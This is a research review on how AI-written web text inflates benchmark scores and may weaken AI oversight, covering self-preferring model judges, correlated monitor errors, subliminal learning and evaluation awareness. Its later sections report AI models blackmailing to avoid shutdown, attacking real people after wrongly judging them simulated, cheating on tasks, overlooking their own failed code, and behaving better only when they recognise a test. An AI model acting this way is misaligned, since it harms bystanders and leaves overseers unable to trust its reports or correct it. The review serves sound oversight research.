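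AI-written text can inflate scores in three ways. Tests that use text from the recent web become easier because that text is more predictable. Questions written by models may be easier for other models to answer. A model that marks answers may also give higher scores to familiar wording.

The simplest case is a test of how well a model predicts text. Recent web pages suit this test because a model can't have trained on pages that appeared after its training data was collected. But AI-written text usually has lower entropy and so is easier to predict. As it spreads, each year's model could look better than the last without having improved.

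### When models write the questions

For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests that people had created. One, CondaQA, tests whether a reader understands negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still use the guitar. In an edited version, only the car survives, so the answer changes. The other, DROP, has questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage.

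After several rounds of revising the prompts, 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions met the original guidelines. Researchers who compared the edits generally preferred GPT-4 Turbo's to the human ones. But the generated versions were easier for models, and the models ranked in a different order on the human-written edits.

The generated versions may be easier because they are simpler, not because their style is familiar. Gill and colleagues think the researchers preferred the generated edits for their simplicity. DROP's writers also had to find questions that an older model got wrong, a condition Gill and colleagues did not set for GPT-4 Turbo. Whatever the reason, a developer who switched to the generated versions would report higher scores.

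Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*. Tests from their automatic system matched or beat human-written ones on every measure they used. They designed the set of measures themselves, so the result depends on whether those measures capture what makes a test useful.

A question that is easy for a model may still be hard for a person. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) reports that 25 students on an operating-systems course scored lower on questions written with a model's help than on questions people wrote alone. The model-assisted questions were closer to the textbook. The study didn't test models, but that closeness would probably help a model trained on the textbook.

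Some test makers now divide the writing among several models and have people check the results. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) describes a test about indirect and playful Chinese online comments. Two models wrote questions about each of 3,200 exchanges, and the developers rotated the models so that each wrote a similar number. Human reviewers then rejected 1,660 of 6,395 questions. Rotation keeps one model's style from dominating a test, but it can't remove habits that all the models share.

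### How test questions get into training data

Leaks of test questions into training data were a problem before chatbots, and AI-written text makes them harder to find. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes several ways that questions get into web corpora. Some tests, including one based on the American mathematics competition AIME, use questions that were already on the web. Other quizzes copy test questions, and blog posts and research papers quote them as examples. Most of the leaks included the answer as well as the question.

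Developers usually look for leaked test material by searching training data for long runs of words that also appear in the tests. *FLUX* describes such a search of about 62 million documents, which found only 243 that overlapped with any of nine tests. But this method catches only exact or nearly exact copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that paraphrases, discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can still help a model find the answer. Chatbots can produce paraphrases and explanations in seconds, and users may post them anywhere.

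Training on reworded test questions can also raise scores on the rest of the test. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on such questions, at about the rate they occur in real corpora, also improved on other questions from the same test, but not on related tests. The models seem to have become better at that particular test without gaining a broader ability. Removing the leaked questions from the test would therefore not fully correct the score.

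### Do model judges favour their own answers?

Developers often use a model as a judge to mark answers that have no single correct wording. Żatuchin recounts two early findings about such judges, both from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked judges' preference for their own text to their ability to recognise it. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, whether or not they had written it. Later researchers have tried to find out how much of judges' preference for their own text is unfair, since a good model's answers may deserve higher scores.

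In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model acting as judge chose its own bad answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. Judges often chose that one too, apparently because they were unsure which answer was right. Across 16 models and nine sets of questions, this uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

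The part that remained was larger in more capable models within the Qwen family. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 3 percentage points, and one with 72 billion parameters did so by 19 points.

Self-preference can persist when a program can establish the right verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly marked 38% of its own failures as passes, compared with an average of 1.9% for failed code from other companies' models. Some of this gap arises because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But in most groups of code that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5 was still at least seven times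 as likely to overlook failures in its own code. This isn't necessarily because it favors its own style, since a model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it again when judging.

Most of the other models had a much weaker bias in this test, and two had none. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with those of a panel and adjusted for the judge's overall strictness. The smallest Gemma model raised its own score by about 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by nearly 5. Differences of that size could decide which of two leading models ranks higher.

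Some models are biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers of nearly equal quality. According to Żatuchin's summary, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the alternatives. More capable models were often no fairer.

Judges can also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models compare answers, but never let a model judge its own answers. On average, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in other families. Controlling for human opinions of the answers' quality did not reduce the effect.

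Hiding the models' names does little to stop models from favoring their own answers when they act as judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%.

Models used as judges can overrate AI-written text, including text from other models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people rated human and AI stories about equally on most of 11 measures. A model judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave all of them perfect scores on several measures, including originality. Because those originality scores can't go any higher, this judge can't show whether later models write more original stories.

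*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared the marks that models and human examiners gave to AI-written work for a Polish legal exam. The marks for style and language were similar, but the models gave higher marks for content and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners noted. The models used as markers included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may find more of these faults.

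### Does low perplexity explain the preference?

Low perplexity seems to explain part of judges' preference for answers from related models. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave the tokens in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave those in other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the preference by 61%. That figure is based on a correlation and may overstate the role of perplexity, since related models also share traits other than predictable wording.

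Pombal and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the quarter of texts most predictable to each judge. Judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook failures in their own code as in code from unrelated models. For medical advice, the ratio was only 1.03, and on a test of simple instructions, such as using no commas, the preference for their own answers disappeared. Recognition seems to matter more in programming. Judges were 1.88 times as likely to overlook failures in their own code as in other models' code when they identified it as theirs, but less likely when they didn't.

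*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only modest correlations between perplexity and preference, of about −0.3 to −0.4. When two answers were equally predictable, a judge still tended to favour English over Chinese.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models judge selections instead of their own prose. Self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. But telling a judge that something was its own work changed the score even when the work was identical, which perplexity can't explain.

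None of these studies compares successive generations of judges trained on increasing amounts of AI-written text, so it is unclear whether judges' preference for such text grows as it becomes more common in training data.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the same five averaged 86%.

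The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 2.2% of its answers wrong. If those errors had been random, it would have passed only about 70% of the groups under the stricter rule. It passed 92.4%, so most of its errors must have come from a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed, and half from questions that it missed only on some tries.

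Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Models often misjudged positions or miscounted objects, especially partly hidden ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score under the stricter rule rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

A model can't use articles about keys, however predictable, to count the keys on a ring in a new picture. More web text would therefore probably do little to reduce these errors, although Kelly and colleagues did not test this directly. Models are improving at vision by other means. Under the stricter rule, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% on the visual tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62%.

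More text could even make one kind of error worse. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either answered the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed an important detail, or accepted a false premise. If people and chatbots keep posting the well-known version, later models may become more likely to give its answer even when the question has changed.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. People answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers didn't test them on the variants or on repeated tries.

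### Fairer tests and their limits

Test makers can avoid AI-written material by using human text from before chatbots, but models have probably already trained on much of it. New questions are less likely to be in the training data, so Pombal and colleagues used only programming problems from after 4 January 2025. But a model may have helped to write a new question. Supervised people could write new questions without AI, though this costs more. If a test mixes human-written and model-written questions, its makers can report a separate score for each kind, so that nobody mistakes a change in the mixture for progress.

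Private tests reduce the risk of leaks. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. But outsiders can't check private questions, and mistakes are common. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups during their own checks for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. A private test can still favor some models over others. Most of the image questions used pictures generated by Google's Gemini, although models from other companies scored best on them.

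Using judges from several model families reduces self-preference. With a panel of five families, Pombal and colleagues found less bias and equal or better accuracy, but some bias remained. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the choice of panel changed 18.5% of the results. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time.

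Panels of judges from different companies work best when answers are short and clearly right or wrong. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three such judges all agreed on 92% of short answers in English and 97% in Kiswahili, and showed no meaningful preference for their own companies' models. Mixed panels are less useful for stories or product descriptions, because they can't cancel out a shared bias toward AI-written text.

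Machine-checked proofs and running code avoid this kind of inflation. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so familiar wording can't help. Kelly and colleagues cite as a recent advance the machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. Because the problem was open, no model could have copied the solution from its training data. Ordinary programming tests don't have that protection, since a program copied from a leaked solution will still pass.

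For other work, test makers can score real outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true or a repair lasted. These outcomes take time and depend on more than the model. Scores can also rise because people have made the task easier, for example by documenting a software project more clearly for coding agents. Running last year's model on this year's tasks would show how much of the improvement came from the tasks.

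## What does this do to human oversight of AI?

People oversee AI by auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body. People can't read everything that AI agents do, so developers typically use one advanced model to monitor another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Both models may have learned from much of the same text.

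AI-written text on the web could weaken human oversight in three ways. An AI monitor may miss the same problems as the model it watches. A model may pick up traits from another model's text even though nobody can see those traits by reading it. And text about AI may change how models behave, or help them recognise tests. There is good evidence that models share errors and that text about AI can affect their behaviour, but very little on how much AI-written web text contributes to either.

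### When two checkers miss the same thing

Suppose a model checks an agent's actions and misses 10% of the dangerous ones, and a second checker also misses 10%. The share that gets past both is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did).

If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, 1% of dangerous actions get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second instead misses 60% of the actions that the first missed, 6% get past both (0.1 × 0.6). A second checker that missed 30% of dangerous actions but failed independently of the first would do better, because only 3% would get past both.

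*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

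Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so their 60% measures something different from the 60% in the example. Their result shows that comparing two models' answers is a weak way to catch mistakes, because models that are both wrong often give the same answer.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An organisation that buys two checkers from different companies therefore can't assume that their errors will be independent.

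Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the score used in the study corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that each get 90% of ten-option questions right would agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is 0.47. More capable models had higher scores, even though each comparison involved models from different developers.

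Shared errors also affect models that judge answers without an answer key, because a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model, but 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. Judges may therefore prefer related models because of shared mistakes as well as familiar wording.

Differences between models also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, a small-scale version of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. The larger models improved more on tasks where the larger and smaller model had made different mistakes. This link became much weaker, but didn't disappear, after they allowed for the gap in accuracy between the two.

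Neither study shows that shared text causes shared errors. Good models may give the same wrong answer because it is tempting, or because the answer key has a mistake. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend. However, they didn't vary the training text. Vu and colleagues did, and their two models' answers became more alike, but the study measured similarity of meaning, not shared mistakes. A direct test would train pairs of models on corpora with more or less text in common, then compare how often both fail on the same case.

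Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of monitoring, since a model that fails an exam question may still detect that an agent has deleted a log file. The newer code-checking test by Pombal and colleagues is closer to real oversight. In that test, GPT-5 missed a far larger share of failures in its own code than in code from other companies' models. Using another company's model as the checker should therefore help, even if the two aren't fully independent. Ordinary security software can add a more independent check, because a rule that blocks an agent from opening a folder works the same way whatever text the agent and its monitor were trained on.

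### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to that trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A "student" model trained on the remaining output often began to name owls as its favourite animal, although anyone inspecting the training data would have seen only numbers.

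Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. A small change to a model's weights that makes it favour owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training a student with the same starting weights on those numbers tends to move its weights in a similar direction, so the student tends to pick up the preference for owls too. In their experiments, the trait did not pass between models that started from different random weights.

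Researchers have since disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The paper reports no transfer when all the weights are trained. Feng and colleagues found the same difference between the two methods when they trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. LoRA therefore makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary for it.

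Nief and colleagues also object that the preference may depend on context, and this objection still stands. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's standard instructions at the start of each prompt. When tested with the same instructions, the student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers. Without them, it did so in at most about 13%, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues used the same standard instructions in training and testing, so their results don't show whether the preference survives a change of context.

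The trait a student acquires may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that preferences for similar animals, cities or colours tended to rise together, and that another preference often rose more than the teacher's own. An auditor who tested only for the teacher's trait could miss the larger change.

### Does this happen with text from the web?

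Most AI-written text on the web comes from models that don't share starting weights with the next model trained on it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this case in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained small Pythia and OLMo models on number lists from teachers that favoured an animal, and compared them with controls trained on lists from a teacher without that preference.

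| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
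| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can happen without a shared starting point, but it is usually far weaker. In some of the strongest cases of transfer between different Pythia models, the students had trained on numbers for so long that they had become worse at ordinary language. The preference passed between different models more consistently when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which web pages don't contain.

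*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the weaker transfer. A trait corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activity. Pushing a model in that direction helped it predict text the same model had written while it had the trait, but was less reliable for another model's text. Much of the hidden signal therefore seems to be specific to one model.

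Ordinary prose may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions. Filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country, but the preference still passed to other models. Later researchers found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and language models could often spot these traces. Transfer through prose is closer to what happens on the web, and it is easier to audit because the signal is at least partly visible.

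A web crawl mixes human writing with text from many models, so the models' individual quirks should partly cancel out, but traits they share would not. Feng and colleagues found that transfer was stronger with more distinct examples, which the web has in large numbers, but all of their examples came from one teacher model. None of the studies covered here measures subliminal learning from ordinary crawled pages. The risk is clearer when developers fine-tune a model on text from a closely related model, as they often do when they use synthetic data deliberately. Most experiments also involve simple preferences, so it is uncertain how easily a harmful trait, such as a tendency to deceive, would spread this way.

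### Do stories about bad AI make AI behave badly?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on different amounts of text about AI. For some models, synthetic articles, stories and papers made up about 1% of the training text. The models answered questions about situations such as designing a successor. Each question had one acceptable option and one "misaligned" option, such as making the successor secretly loyal to its predecessor.

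| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to situations the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. The model trained on the most text about misbehaving AI chose misbehaviour about half the time, as it would by guessing, so it showed no real preference for it.

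The good examples still helped after the models were trained further as chatbots. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the chatbot trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which later training could discourage. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted.

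These models were too small to carry out long tasks, so the questions measured which answers they chose, not how they would act as agents. Each version was trained only once, so small differences are hard to interpret.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied larger models at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one test, an AI agent in a fictional company can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers suspected that Claude treated the scene as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scene had a different name. This result fits their explanation but doesn't identify which training texts were responsible.

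They then trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

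Documents can also change what a model infers from its own behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which a model that learned to cheat on tasks began to misbehave in other ways. Training on pretraining-style documents that broke the association between cheating and being a bad AI eliminated this wider misbehaviour.

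All of these results come from concentrated, deliberately written text. The closest evidence on ordinary web text comes from Tice and colleagues. When they removed most writing about AI from the training data, the model's misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. But their filter removed news, research and fiction together, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

### Do published tests help models recognise tests?

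Models can often detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2025), which tests AI systems for deception, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes described the exact purpose of a test in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of each of six newer open-weight models distinguished tests from real use. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess how well aligned a leading model was, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

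Anthropic's audits suggest that this recognition affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema notes that these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

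*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one added line, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, tests that a model recognises will make it look more honest than it is.

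A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, so a monitor from another company might accept the same bad reasoning, although the investigation didn't test this.

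It is much less clear whether models learn to recognise tests by reading about them. Accounts of these tests very probably reach training corpora, as exam-style test questions do. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussions of monitoring could help models tell when someone is reading their reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues took a related precaution by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test. Neither the suggestion nor the precaution is evidence that reading about tests has this effect.

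*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses the most suggestive finding, which concerns patterns of internal activity that became stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's alignment training. Many were associated with tests or fakeness, and one was labelled "rationalism and AI safety". The model may therefore connect tests with writing that discusses them. But the label is only a researcher's summary of when the pattern is active, and the connection could have come from the tests themselves.

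Models might also recognise tests because the tests look artificial. An inbox that happens to contain evidence of an affair just before a shutdown, for example, may look contrived even to a model that has never read about AI safety. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used a simple classifier on a Llama model's internal activity to judge how authentic test prompts seemed.

A direct experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on data that includes published accounts of tests and one on data without them, and compare how often they recognise new tests. Tice and colleagues have released models that differ mainly in how much text about AI they were trained on. These could be used for a first attempt, though they may be too small to recognise many tests.

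Published tests could mislead auditors even if models never recognise them. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios similar to their own tests, its scores improved on those tests but not on broader automated audits. If web pages describe a test and the right way to behave in it, a model might learn to pass that test without behaving any better elsewhere.

### Could the same text make oversight easier?

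If AI behaviour depends on training text in predictable ways, auditors may be able to find problems before training starts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests a system that predicts how much misalignment a fine-tuning dataset will cause, then removes the riskiest examples. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, training on the unfiltered data raised the misalignment score by 0.13, and training on the filtered data raised it by 0.09. Training on a random half of the data raised it by 0.21, which suggests that the amount of data also matters or that the measurement is noisy.

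Auditors will not always be able to tell what a model will learn by reading its training data. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the same 25,800 number lists and varied only the training method. One student barely changed, while another developed a strong preference for cats. Auditors would need to know the training method as well as the data.

Shared errors help auditors in one way, because a flaw found in one model is a good reason to look for it in others. Järviniemi and colleagues did this when they tested other companies' models for the faulty reasoning they had seen in Mythos 5. Uniform writing might also help monitors, since an unusual step would stand out more against predictable text. That is still conjecture, and there is little sign of it in recent models. UK AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.
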